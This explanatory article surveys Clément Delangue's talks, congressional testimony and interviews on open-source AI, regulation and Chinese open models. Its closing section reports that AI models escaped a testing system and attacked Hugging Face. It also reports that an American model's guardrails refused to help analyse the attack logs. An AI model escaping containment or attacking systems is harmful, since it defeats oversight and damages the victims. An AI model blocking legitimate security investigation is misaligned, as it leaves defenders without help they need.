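# Clément Delangue's interviews and talks on open-source AI

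## Delangue, Hugging Face and the meaning of open AI

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, whose website is the largest for sharing AI models. From 2022 to 2025 he argued on podcasts, at conferences, in the press and before the US Congress that companies and researchers should build AI in the open, so that anyone can obtain, study and change a model.

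Delangue founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 with the engineer Julien Chaumond and the scientist Thomas Wolf. According to the Wikipedia article *Hugging Face*, their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. The company changed direction after Google published a language model called BERT in October 2018. Google's version ran only on TensorFlow, its own software for machine learning (training programs on data, the technique behind nearly all current AI), while most researchers used a rival called PyTorch. In Relentless' *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Delangue recalled that Wolf spent a weekend converting BERT to PyTorch and announced the result on Twitter that Monday. Other researchers soon added their own models to the same collection, which became the platform. Eifling's 2023 profile, *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, reports that when an investor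 later asked why the founders had given the converted BERT away, Delangue answered that it seemed like something a lot of people would want to use. His answer did not include a theory of openness, which he developed later.

The site now holds models, the datasets that people train them on, and small applications that run in a browser. Jensen Huang, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications when his company, the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Most of this is free to use. Florent Daudens, who handled Hugging Face's press relations, said in Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* that the company earns money from expert help for firms setting up their own AI, paid hardware, and a private version of the site for large teams.

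### Degrees of openness

People use "open" to describe quite different arrangements for AI models, and Delangue often uses the word loosely himself. In the most closed arrangement, the developer keeps the model and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 worked this way in 2022. The customer cannot look inside the model, and the developer can change it, reprice it or withdraw it. In Madrona's *Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue and OctoML CEO Luis Ceze*, a podcast from shortly before his company's 2022 funding round, Delangue compared such services to Wix and Squarespace, which let people who cannot write code put up a website, but he objected to a world in which one company does machine learning and everybody else rents it.

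Gated access goes a step further by giving people the model itself, but only if the developer approves them or accepts their purpose. Delangue told TIME in 2023 that Hugging Face lets developers share a model with a chosen group, such as for research only. Outsiders can then examine the model while the developer keeps some control over who has it, at least until someone passes on a copy.

Anyone can download a model's open weights without asking for approval. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does. Daudens gave the example of Whisper, a transcription model whose weights OpenAI has made public, though the company keeps most of its best models closed. One of his colleagues adapted Whisper to run in a web browser, so a journalist can download it, disconnect from the internet and transcribe a confidential interview without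 the recording leaving the laptop.

A model's weights do not show where its behaviour comes from. On the Madrona podcast, Delangue gave the example of BERT. When asked to complete a sentence about a person's job, it gave sharply different answers for a man's name and a woman's, and its first suggestion for a woman was "prostitute". Anybody with the weights can run that test, but they need the text BERT was trained on to trace the bias to its source. For this reason, Delangue thought transparency mattered more for data than for models.

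A full release therefore adds the training data and the code. The usual example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022. It was built by BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face had launched with other groups in April 2021. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022) reported that 900 researchers took part and that the training text covered 46 languages. (Delangue's counts that spring ranged from "almost a thousand" people to over a thousand.) The project also trained the model in public, posting on its website and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which training runs had failed, why, and what the team changed afterwards. BLOOM still falls short of the strictest definition of open source, because its licence forbids a list of harmful uses and the project published a large part of the training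 text but not all of it.

Delangue's arguments depend on different degrees of openness. A company that wants to run a model cheaply on its own machines, or keep its data in-house, needs only the weights. But he also says that openness lets regulators and the public understand how AI systems come to behave as they do. This requires openness much closer to BLOOM's, which most of the models he calls open source do not offer.

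### What Delangue argued in 2022

Three interviews from the spring of 2022 show Delangue's position before ChatGPT made AI a public subject. In April he spoke by video to ScaleUp:AI, a New York conference, in a conversation that SuperDataScience released as *Clem Delangue on Hugging Face and Transformers* (2022). The host, Jon Krohn, asked how it could be good business for a company to give away its most valuable intellectual property with practically no limits on its use.

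Delangue's answer had two parts. First, he expected machine learning to become the default way of building technology, and he thought that no single company, not even Google or Microsoft, could bring that about without the rest of the field. This may well be right, but it does not explain why Hugging Face in particular should work for free. The second part does, because it concerns how the platform grows. Researchers share their models there, the models attract companies, and the companies' presence gives more researchers a reason to share theirs. GitHub had grown the same way. On this account, the free tools started this cycle, and charging for them early would have stifled it.

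He was fairly open about how little money this made. On the Madrona podcast he said that 10,000 companies used the platform for free and that a smaller share paid for extras, mostly firms in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. He also hoped to earn money by connecting companies with computing power, since those that choose a model on the site need somewhere to run it. SiliconANGLE put the company's 2021 revenue at under $10 million. Attracted by the platform's adoption, investors led by Lux Capital put in $100 million in May 2022 at a reported valuation of $2 billion, more than 200 times its 2021 revenue.

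The bet has done well since. Daudens reported a profitable quarter around the end of 2024, and *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. Most of the figures come from the company, though, and they are not always consistent. In April 2022 Delangue spoke of 30,000 open models and 10,000 companies; a month later SiliconANGLE gave more than 100,000 models and more than 100,000 organisations, so the two sets of figures almost certainly measure different things.

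He made a political case as well as a business one. On the day of the funding announcement, he told VentureBeat that there was "a big risk of keeping machine learning power very concentrated" in a few hands, especially those of companies without a record of doing right by the community. He had already complained to Madrona about organisations that were starting to withhold their models. He said some models were too powerful to be held only by a couple of very large organisations, and that publishing them would let other researchers reduce their biases and act as a counterweight.

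Developers who withhold a model often cite its power as the reason, but Delangue sees that power as a reason to share it. Who is right depends on whether a powerful model is more dangerous if strangers can use it or if its owner alone controls it, and in 2022 Delangue hardly discussed what strangers might do. By harm he mainly meant bias, and his remedies were documentation ("model cards" that describe what a model can and cannot do), tools for testing data, and human judgement in sensitive uses such as hiring. He did reject the familiar defence that a tool is neutral and only its users do harm, and he told Madrona that companies should build their values into their products.

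He was also sceptical about size. Very large models, he joked, are to machine learning what Formula 1 is to the car industry: good publicity, and a way to learn by pushing everything to the limit, but nobody drives one to work. He admitted that even the largest open models on his own site got only modest use. He argued for BigScience on the grounds that if the main product of such a model is what its builders learn, training it in secret wastes most of the value. His point about learning holds up well, but his point about practical use was outdated within months, because ChatGPT put a very large model into everyday use and became, as Eifling notes, the fastest-growing app in history. Delangue nevertheless repeated the comparison in Unsupervised Learning's *Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue on The Future of Open vs Closed* (2023).

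### His main appearances, 2022 to 2025

Delangue's emphasis changed with events. In May 2022, The Robot Brains Podcast's *Clement Delangue of Hugging Face on building the GitHub of machine learning* still focused on the long-term benefit of scientists sharing their work. A year later, his interview with the investment podcast 20VC (2023) was about the contest between open and closed AI. That June he argued for openness before Congress, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

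By autumn 2024, Delangue was talking more about specialised models, which a company builds or adapts for one kind of task. In *Building the Open Source AI Revolution*, an episode of Gilbert and Rosenthal's podcast ACQ2 (2024), he said that thousands of companies would have their own specialised models instead of all renting from a few suppliers. Three days later, The MAD Podcast's *The $4.5B Platform Driving the Open Source AI Revolution* (2024) covered the spread of open AI from text to sound and video.

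In 2025 Delangue talked about China and money. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) summarised his complaint that American labs each pay for the same expensive training, while Chinese labs spread the cost by publishing their models. In November, Axios' *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says* (2025) reported his forecast about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The same month, he told the Internet History Podcast (2025) about his career and the need for many kinds of model.

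| Date | Where | Kind of event | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2022 | Madrona | Podcast | Withholding powerful models harms the field |
| April 2022 | ScaleUp:AI, via SuperDataScience | Conference interview | No single company can build machine learning alone |
| 9 May 2022 | VentureBeat | Press interview | A few companies should not hold the power over AI |
| May 2022 | The Robot Brains Podcast | Podcast | Open science pays off in the long term |
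| 22 February 2023 | Unsupervised Learning | Podcast | Large closed models resemble Formula 1 cars |
| Spring 2023 | "Woodstock of AI", San Francisco, via Eifling | Speech to users | AI owes its progress to open science and open source |
| 12 May 2023 | 20VC | Podcast | The future of AI is open |
| 22 June 2023 | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Testimony | Open AI serves the national interest |
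| 2023 | TIME | Edited interview | Concentrated power is the biggest risk |
| 14 October 2024 | ACQ2 | Podcast | Thousands of companies will have their own models |
| 17 October 2024 | The MAD Podcast | Podcast | Communities should drive AI development |
| 24 June 2025 | TBPN Digest | Interview | US labs duplicate costs that Chinese labs share |
| 18 November 2025 | Axios | Conference interview | The bubble is in LLMs, not in AI as a whole |
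| November 2025 | Internet History Podcast | Podcast | The world needs many kinds of model |
| 1 December 2025 | Relentless | Podcast | AI tends towards control by a few companies |

He also gave interviews in French. *Clement Delangue*, a page in the online directory PrometheusRoot, lists two for the podcast Génération Do It Yourself, in 2022 and 2024.

### His interest, and the weight of his words

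Delangue gains if people accept his case for open source. He told Relentless that he and his co-founders had built the company so that it, and they, would do well if open source became more popular. He presented this as a virtue, explaining that he tends not to trust people too much and prefers to trust systems and incentives. That is a sound rule, and it applies to him too. Every developer who publishes a model gives his platform more to offer, so his incentives would lead him to praise openness whether or not it was safer, cheaper or fairer. His claims about safety, cost and competition may still be right, but they need support from people who do not profit from them.

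Hugging Face's investors have ties to some of the places where Delangue speaks or where others write about him. Eifling wrote the admiring profile for Sequoia Capital, an investor in Hugging Face. TIME discloses that its owner runs Salesforce, another investor. When Delangue testified in June 2023, one of the four other witnesses was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's funding round the year before.

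His warnings about concentration are also in some tension with his own company's position. He told Relentless that Hugging Face had grown so large that it no longer made sense to go to another platform, or to start one. Its users are still better off than a closed lab's customers, since anyone can download an open model from Hugging Face and host it elsewhere. But the network effect he described in 2022 as a reason to share also tends to make one company central to that sharing.

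How much weight to give Delangue's exact words also depends on the occasion. He prepared his written testimony to Congress in advance, for a permanent record, and afterwards answered further questions from the committee, so it is fair to hold him to its wording. TIME condensed and edited its interview, so the emphasis may be partly the magazine's. Podcasts give him room to explain himself, but software often produces the transcripts. Madrona's transcript turns EleutherAI, a well-known group that publishes open models, into "Editor AI", and the Relentless transcript gets the name of Hugging Face's own robot wrong. His remarks on stage are the least considered. At the Axios event, as Axios later quoted him, he said "I think the LLM bubble might be bursting next year", which is much more tentative than the headline.

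## The 2023 testimony and interviews on safety and regulation

On 22 June 2023, Delangue was one of five witnesses at a House Science Committee hearing on how Congress could support AI that serves the national interest. He submitted a written statement with links to research and gave a five-minute speech. The two differ on some important points.

In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) discussed the strangers who might use an open model, a subject he had hardly touched in 2022. "A fully open system with broader access can attract malicious actors", he wrote. He weighed this against the risks of a fully closed system, which researchers, auditors and democratic institutions often cannot inspect, and which can hide illegal or harmful data. People can misuse either kind, so both need safeguards. He left the concession about malicious actors out of the spoken version.

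### Ethical openness

Delangue's answer to misuse was "ethical openness", a combination of documentation, control over access and moderation by the community.

Documentation mostly means model cards, of which Hugging Face had more than 250,000. Delangue argued that, besides informing users, the cards make developers less likely to continue in a direction if they have to write down a serious risk, and give later reviewers a paper trail. This is plausible for developers with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't prevent misuse by a stranger who downloads the finished model.

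Controlling access could stop such a stranger. In his speech, Delangue mentioned gated access and staged release, in which the developer starts with a limited version or a small group of users and widens access as experience accumulates. Both methods work by making the model less open, and neither works once a copy has leaked.

Moderation comes last, after a model or dataset is published. Users report harmful ones, and the platform labels, restricts or removes them. TIME paraphrased Delangue as saying that the platform's community standards prevent harmful models from proliferating. That claim is too strong, because removing a model from one website does not delete the copies people already have.

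His other safeguards have the same weakness. He cited licences that forbid harmful uses and the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. But a licence only helps against people the developer can find and sue, and people who run a model on their own computers can remove the filter. Ethical openness deals reasonably well with careless developers and the biased models that worried Delangue in 2022, but it is weak against malicious actors. That weakness hardly mattered for most of what was on his site in 2023, such as translation and speech recognition tools, but it matters for the most capable models, which became the focus of the committee's argument about safety.

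### Watermarking and the Stanford scores

Delangue gave Congress two examples of openness making AI safer. One was watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can recognise it later. A language model chooses each word from several likely candidates, and a watermark nudges these choices into a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. According to Delangue, researchers at the University of Maryland did their popular work on watermarking with OPT, a language model that Meta had released, and Hugging Face worked with them on tools for trying it out. The researchers needed access to the model because they had to change how it chose words, and an ordinary API gives outsiders little ability to do that.

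The watermarking example supports the claim that outsiders can do safety research on open models that would be hard to do on closed ones. But that research does not make the open models themselves safer. Although the method came from work on an open model, companies that run closed models are best placed to use it because they can watermark everything their customers receive, while anyone who runs an open model at home can leave the watermark out.

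His other example was a week-old Stanford study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). It came out on 15 June, the day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The researchers graded ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks, against the draft. They found 22 requirements in it, picked the 12 that they could judge from public information, and gave each developer from 0 to 4 points on each, for a maximum of 48. BLOOM came first with 36. Among better-known models, Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023).

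Delangue wrote that BLOOM's developers had scored above 75%, but their score was 36 out of 48, which is exactly 75%, and the researchers had written "at least". That error is trivial, but his use of the result in his speech matters more. In writing, he had fairly used it to argue that open systems can comply better with regulation and that openness helps outside scrutiny. In the speech, as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology recorded it, he cited BLOOM's score as one of "many examples of safer AI thanks to openness".

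The score mostly measures disclosure, so a developer that thoroughly documented a dangerous model could still score well. Five of the 12 requirements, worth 20 of the 48 points, cover the data and computing power used in training, and a developer earns those points largely by publishing information. The open-model group EleutherAI got 19 of the 20. Several other requirements also involve disclosure, such as reporting how the model performs on standard tests.

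The closed models did better on the requirements that came closer to covering what happens after release. PaLM 2 got 11 of the 12 points for deployment, and Bommasani and colleagues explained that a developer who publishes a model finds it much harder to monitor or influence how people use it. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported that closed models also scored higher on risk mitigation. Klyman told Axios that developers often do not disclose how well their mitigations work, so outsiders cannot tell how risky some of the models are. The researchers had also left out a few of the draft's most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside.

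Publishing a model was not enough to earn a high score either, since the researchers also counted LLaMA as an open release and it scored below GPT-4. BLOOM did well because BigScience had published far more than weights. The study is good evidence that the fullest kind of openness leads to disclosure, but it provides little evidence about the open-weight models that make up most of what Delangue calls open source.

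### Regulating uses or models

Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked Delangue how Congress could avoid regulations that stifle innovation. Delangue answered that AI is too broad for one set of rules. He said Congress should treat it like software and regulate its final uses, field by field, with most attention to the riskier ones. Under such a system, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would answer to its usual regulator, and nobody would regulate the model itself.

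There are good arguments for this approach. Many agencies already have the necessary powers. Lucas gave the example of the Department of Transportation, which can set standards for self-driving cars. The approach also puts the burden on whoever uses a model for something risky, rather than on the student who published it. Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow and former Twitter executive, told the committee that good governance helps innovation, but even she thought that onerous licensing would stop people from harmless experiments.

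Just before Delangue spoke, Lucas had asked Jason Matheny, president of the policy research organisation RAND, to compare rules for particular uses of AI with broad restrictions on it. Matheny replied that with large foundation models, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use ...". He wanted developers to test the models themselves, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a system cause harm or fail. In his opening statement, he had also proposed that companies report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 calculations.

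The comparison with software works best for organisations that expect to obey the law, such as banks, hospitals and carmakers. Someone who uses a model to write malware is already breaking the law, and no agency supervises malware writers. Matheny was worried about cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation, where a rule about final use applies only after someone has decided to ignore it. His proposal was compatible with Delangue's, however. A threshold meant for the very largest models would have exempted nearly all of the 200,000 models that Delangue said were on his platform, and Congress could still have regulated ordinary uses field by field.

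The two came closest to a direct argument when Brian Babin of Texas asked how the country could keep basic AI research open while limiting threats to national security. Matheny said the government should require some red teaming and evaluation before anyone publishes the largest models, because nobody can take them back afterwards. This is the hardest point for Delangue's side to answer. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model for all its customers or switch it off, but it can't do either to copies of weights it has published.

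Delangue asked to add something about ensuring that open source is safe. What he added was about competition: secrecy, he said, slows down the United States more than it slows down China. He may have been right, but he offered no evidence, and it was an answer to another question. It told Congress what secrecy might cost, when Matheny had asked for a test before release and not for secrecy. A better reply was available in Delangue's own written testimony, where he had argued that open models let many more people look for faults and work on safety techniques. That would at least have met Matheny on his own ground, though it would not have explained what to do about a fault that people find after release. (Ted Lieu of California later challenged the point about competition itself, asking how America could lead if its rivals simply copied its open work.)

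Darrell Issa of California asked Delangue whether training AI on copyrighted books could really be "fair use", the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Delangue compared Hugging Face to a library. Society accepts libraries because they serve public progress, he said, and it should accept the use of copyrighted material for open science and open source, while treating private commercial use differently. That distinction is hard to maintain, since companies build commercial products on open models, including models from his site. His further point, that nobody can tell which copyrighted works went into a closed system, was stronger. Bommasani and colleagues had just found that few developers disclosed anything about the copyright status of their data. Developers would have to publish or at least describe their training data, since here too publishing the weights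 is not enough.

### Concentrated power as the greater risk

That September, TIME asked Delangue about the argument that dangerous AI is easier to control when only a few big companies have it. He answered that the biggest risk is "power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few", especially for-profit companies. He said wider access creates "counterpowers" and makes regulation possible, because regulators cannot regulate what they cannot examine. The same month, in the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, he defended open models as safe and as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power.

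This is a better argument than the one about China because it compares the risks of openness with those of the alternative. It depends on three separate claims: that concentrated power is worse than misuse, that openness creates counterpowers that reduce the danger, and that regulators need openness to see what they are regulating.

Delangue asserted that concentration was worse, but he did not estimate how much harm strangers could do with a powerful model. Matheny's point about release also counts against this claim. Governments can fine, regulate or break up a company that has grown too powerful, but they cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. One could reply that governments often act late, and that a company far enough ahead in AI might become too strong to govern. That worry is serious, but it supports supervising the few companies at the frontier at least as much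 as it supports publishing models.

The cost of computing weakens the claim about counterpowers. At the June hearing Shahin Farshchi, the Lux Capital partner who had invested in Hugging Face, said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. He added that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investors' own computers. People who download a model's weights can use and adapt it, but they cannot afford to train its successor. As long as they depend on a large company to keep publishing models, they can do little to counter its power. Delangue partly recognised this, since he asked Congress to support the National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and other resources.

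It is also disputed whether more counterpowers mean less danger. In 2026 Delangue told the newsletter Turing Post that security depends on having more defenders than attackers, making attacks expensive and repairing systems quickly. Restricting a powerful model to a few users therefore creates what he called an asymmetry, because an attacker may get hold of the model when defenders don't have its capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares this concern in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, but argues that defenders need a better model first, whereas open release can give them at most an equal one. If both sides get the same model on the same day, he argues, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Attackers also used to be short of skilled people, and AI removes that handicap.

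Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the period just after a powerful new model appears, while Delangue's is stronger later, when the capability has spread anyway and defenders who still lack it are worse off. Delangue's argument also covers only part of the problem. When the Turing Post interviewer asked him about bioweapons and deepfakes, he replied with cybersecurity, where a defender can patch a faulty program in hours, but protecting a population against a new disease takes longer.

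Regulators do need to see into AI systems, but a government can have that access without giving the model to everyone. Chowdhury told the committee in June 2023 that, according to the British government, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would allow access to their models. Delangue argued more sharply in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026) that officials who test a closed model through its API meet guardrails and limits that make it hard to learn what the model can really do. He is right about APIs, and this is a good reason for regulators to insist on testing the model without its guardrails, but it does not show that the public must have the model too.

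### His position in 2026 and the state laws

Delangue later took his argument about concentration to larger audiences. In September 2026 he spoke before the UN Security Council. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) took its headline from his warning that the danger is asymmetry. In November, at a WIRED event in Miami, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction close to zero and said the real danger was development behind closed doors, according to *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

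By June 2026, however, an important part of his defence of open models had changed. In 2022 he had said that some models were too powerful for a couple of large organisations to keep to themselves. In June 2026, when the US government was scrutinising Mythos, a model from the closed lab Anthropic, he told Bloomberg Technology that the most dangerous capabilities were concentrated in the frontier labs, while most open models were smaller and did not add much risk. He therefore thought governments should treat the two differently. This is a sensible argument for leaving small models alone, but because it depends on open models being weaker, it does not support publishing the strongest ones, and it becomes less convincing whenever open models catch up.

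He also told Turing Post that companies that cite safety as a reason not to publish are usually protecting their business. Some surely are, but Delangue is open to the same suspicion because his company depends on published models. Neither side's motives show whether a particular release is dangerous.

American states have since written some of the rules that Congress was discussing in 2023, and the two best-known laws put duties on developers. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 calculations, the figure Matheny had given the committee. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must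 also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

These requirements apply regardless of what customers use the model for. They also apply to developers who publish the weights, since the legal definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The law is weaker than Matheny wanted, because large developers have to summarise their risk assessments but choose the danger thresholds themselves.

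New York's RAISE Act has much the same design. The version in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same computing and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the act is unusual in addressing catastrophic harm, because most state laws and bills on AI are about bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. Those laws and bills are closer to what Delangue had recommended to Lucas.

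So legislators rejected his software comparison for the largest models, but they also spared the small developers he had worried about. By June 2026 he seemed fairly comfortable with that division. He told Bloomberg Technology that it was fair for the government to seek more transparency from the biggest labs, which could bear the cost, but warned against extending such constraints to start-ups and universities. Three months later, after AI agents had attacked his company, he said that existing cybercrime laws were probably sufficient, as Bolt reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). This matches his 2023 position that the law should punish harmful acts rather than restrict the technology. California's legislators were less sure about small developers, and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks too,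 and that the state may then need further laws.

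## Chinese open models and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Near the end of the June 2023 hearing, Ted Lieu told Delangue he generally supported open source. He then asked how America could lead in AI if everything was open and its rivals simply copied it.

Delangue answered that America led because of open science and open source, and that its lead was shrinking as its labs became less open, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. His main example was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer. Nearly all LLMs use this design, including those behind ChatGPT (the "T" stands for "transformer"), so OpenAI built its best-known product on a competitor's published research.

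This is good evidence that openness speeds up the whole field. It doesn't explain why America came out ahead, because researchers in Beijing could read the paper on the same day as researchers in San Francisco. Lieu's explanation was that inventors move to the United States rather than Moscow or Beijing because it has talent, resources, the rule of law and intellectual property laws that stop others from copying their work. He was happy for research to be open, but he did not see how AI companies would make money if they had to publish everything. He said he would like to hear more about that later and turned to another witness, so Delangue never answered that question.

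By the end of 2024 some of the best open models were Chinese, and Delangue himself was worried about that. Lieu had assumed that China would copy what America published.

### Censorship and the balance between countries

Delangue said in a French podcast that China was quickly taking the lead in AI and that censorship was one of his concerns, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. As an example, the article cites users' reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would write a history of the 1980s but stopped at the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that it gave firm answers on whether Taiwan belongs to China. People joked about this on social media, but Delangue thought it would matter once developers built applications on such models. He also warned that if China got far ahead in AI, it could spread cultural norms that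 Western countries might not want.

Delangue also worried that one or two countries would become much stronger in AI than the rest, and he wanted many countries to have it. This extends his argument about big technology companies to countries, and it applies to American dominance as much as Chinese dominance.

Openness helps with censorship, up to a point. A customer who uses a Chinese model through an API gets whatever answers its developer allows, while someone with the weights can test and retrain it. By August 2026 Delangue was relying heavily on this argument. In an interview on *Face the Nation*, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he said that American companies can modify open models and run them themselves, and that this helps make the models safe wherever they come from.

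That is much more relaxed than his position in 2024. Retraining can remove a refusal that a company knows about, but a slight bias in a model's account of history is harder to find, and the weights don't show where it came from. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* quotes Landay on the difference between being able to run a model and being able to trust it. Nearly all labs, American and Chinese, offer models that people can run but come "nowhere close" to offering ones they can trust.

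### Sharing the cost of experiments

In 2025 Delangue began to present Chinese openness as an example for America to follow, arguing that sharing research lowers costs. Before a lab trains a model for release, it runs many experiments to find out which designs and data work, and most of them fail. When labs publish what they learn, others can skip some of those experiments instead of paying to repeat them.

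Labs could save a lot of money by sharing experiments. If *N* labs work in secret and each spends *E* on experiments and *F* on a final training run, they spend *N*(*E* + *F*) in total. If they run each experiment only once and share the results, they spend *E* + *NF*, which saves (*N* − 1)*E*. With four labs, and experiments that cost three times as much as the final run, the total falls from 16 times the cost of a final run to 7 times.

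Delangue told TBPN Digest in June 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each paying for nearly identical training runs, while Chinese labs led by DeepSeek spread the cost by publishing their work. Real savings are probably much smaller than this example suggests, and he gave no figure for them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. So there is a lot of money to save, but labs that can draw on the published Chinese work are still not saving most of it.

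One likely reason is that model weights contain the result of the experiments but no record of them. BigScience's public log of failed training runs would help a rival avoid mistakes far more than a finished model does. In discussing whether Chinese labs might all adopt one base model to save money, the newsletter Interconnects similarly distinguishes the process of developing models from a shared foundation that every lab builds on directly. A lab that has to learn the process itself still has to pay for much of the learning.

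The argument also doesn't fully explain why China might overtake America, because the sharing doesn't obviously favour China. American labs can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models too. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of computing power copy those with less, especially when the models are open. Lieu's question applies with the countries swapped: how can China lead if OpenAI can use everything DeepSeek publishes and give nothing back? Delangue's complaint about waste still holds, since the closed American labs duplicate each other's work.

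It is also unclear who pays for the sharing. Some people accuse open-model developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if those accusations are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Part of the saving that Delangue credits to openness would then be a transfer from the companies he criticises. Artzi adds that open-source software depends mainly on donated labour, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy.

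That September, after the Chinese food delivery company Meituan showed an open model with 560 billion parameters, Delangue again called on American labs to share the science behind their models. Zuhair explains in *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* that OpenAI and Anthropic don't do this because they depend on subscriptions and API fees, which secrecy protects. Delangue in effect replied in *Why open source AI became an American national priority* that the country would gain, because it has to lead in open-source AI if it wants to lead in AI. That may be true, but as Lieu pointed out in 2023, a national benefit does not cover an individual lab's costs.

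### Download shares and the frontier

On 2 December 2024, Delangue predicted that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 as a result of leading in open source, according to Improve the News' page *Clement Delangue*. On 3 August 2026, he told CNBC that China was clearly dominating in open models and that he "wouldn't be surprised if they start dominating at the frontier" by the end of that year or in 2027, Quartz reported. He said American labs were "building in silos".

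The main figure he cited was Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. China therefore led by 4.5 percentage points in a period that had ended about six months before he spoke. American models had previously been ahead, so this is a real change, but "dominating" is a strong word for a lead of that size.

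Downloads are also an odd way to measure a race. A company's servers may fetch the same file many times, while a hospital may download a model once and use it every day for a year. A small model for sorting emails counts the same as one that writes software. Most importantly, the count leaves out closed models, which nobody can download. It can show which open models developers choose, but not how many people use ChatGPT instead or which model is better.

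Usage figures are more informative. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the investment firm a16z, reports that open Chinese models reached 30% of usage in some weeks of 2025. The figure comes from a16z's work with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so the share among ordinary users is surely lower. Even so, the figure suggests that people are running these models and not just downloading them.

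The evidence on capability is mixed. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* calls download share "a soft metric" but gives more weight to the models' capabilities. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July 2026 it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard whose judges do not know which model they are judging. American companies still led on many other tests. In early December 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind.

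With a few weeks left, the earlier of Delangue's two dates looks wrong, while 2027 remains possible. His 2024 forecast has held up less well. He said that leading in open models would bring China the lead at the frontier in 2025. China did take the lead in open models, but not at the frontier that year. So far there is little evidence that a lead in open models brings a lead at the frontier, and this is the part of his argument that most needs it.

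Delangue objects to this kind of comparison. He told Turing Post that comparing open weights with a closed API is like comparing an engine with a car, because the API may combine a model with tools or even several other models. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, since a developer who builds good tools around an open model may close much of the gap. But Delangue, like anyone who predicts that China will dominate at the frontier, needs some way of telling who is ahead.

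### Who could read the attack logs

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's testing system and attacked Hugging Face. Delangue has since used the response to the attack as his main argument for open models.

Hugging Face's security team had to work through more than 17,000 log entries. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the team first tried an unnamed model from a leading American company. The model's guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on its own machines. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Forlini. He later said that the team had used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2.

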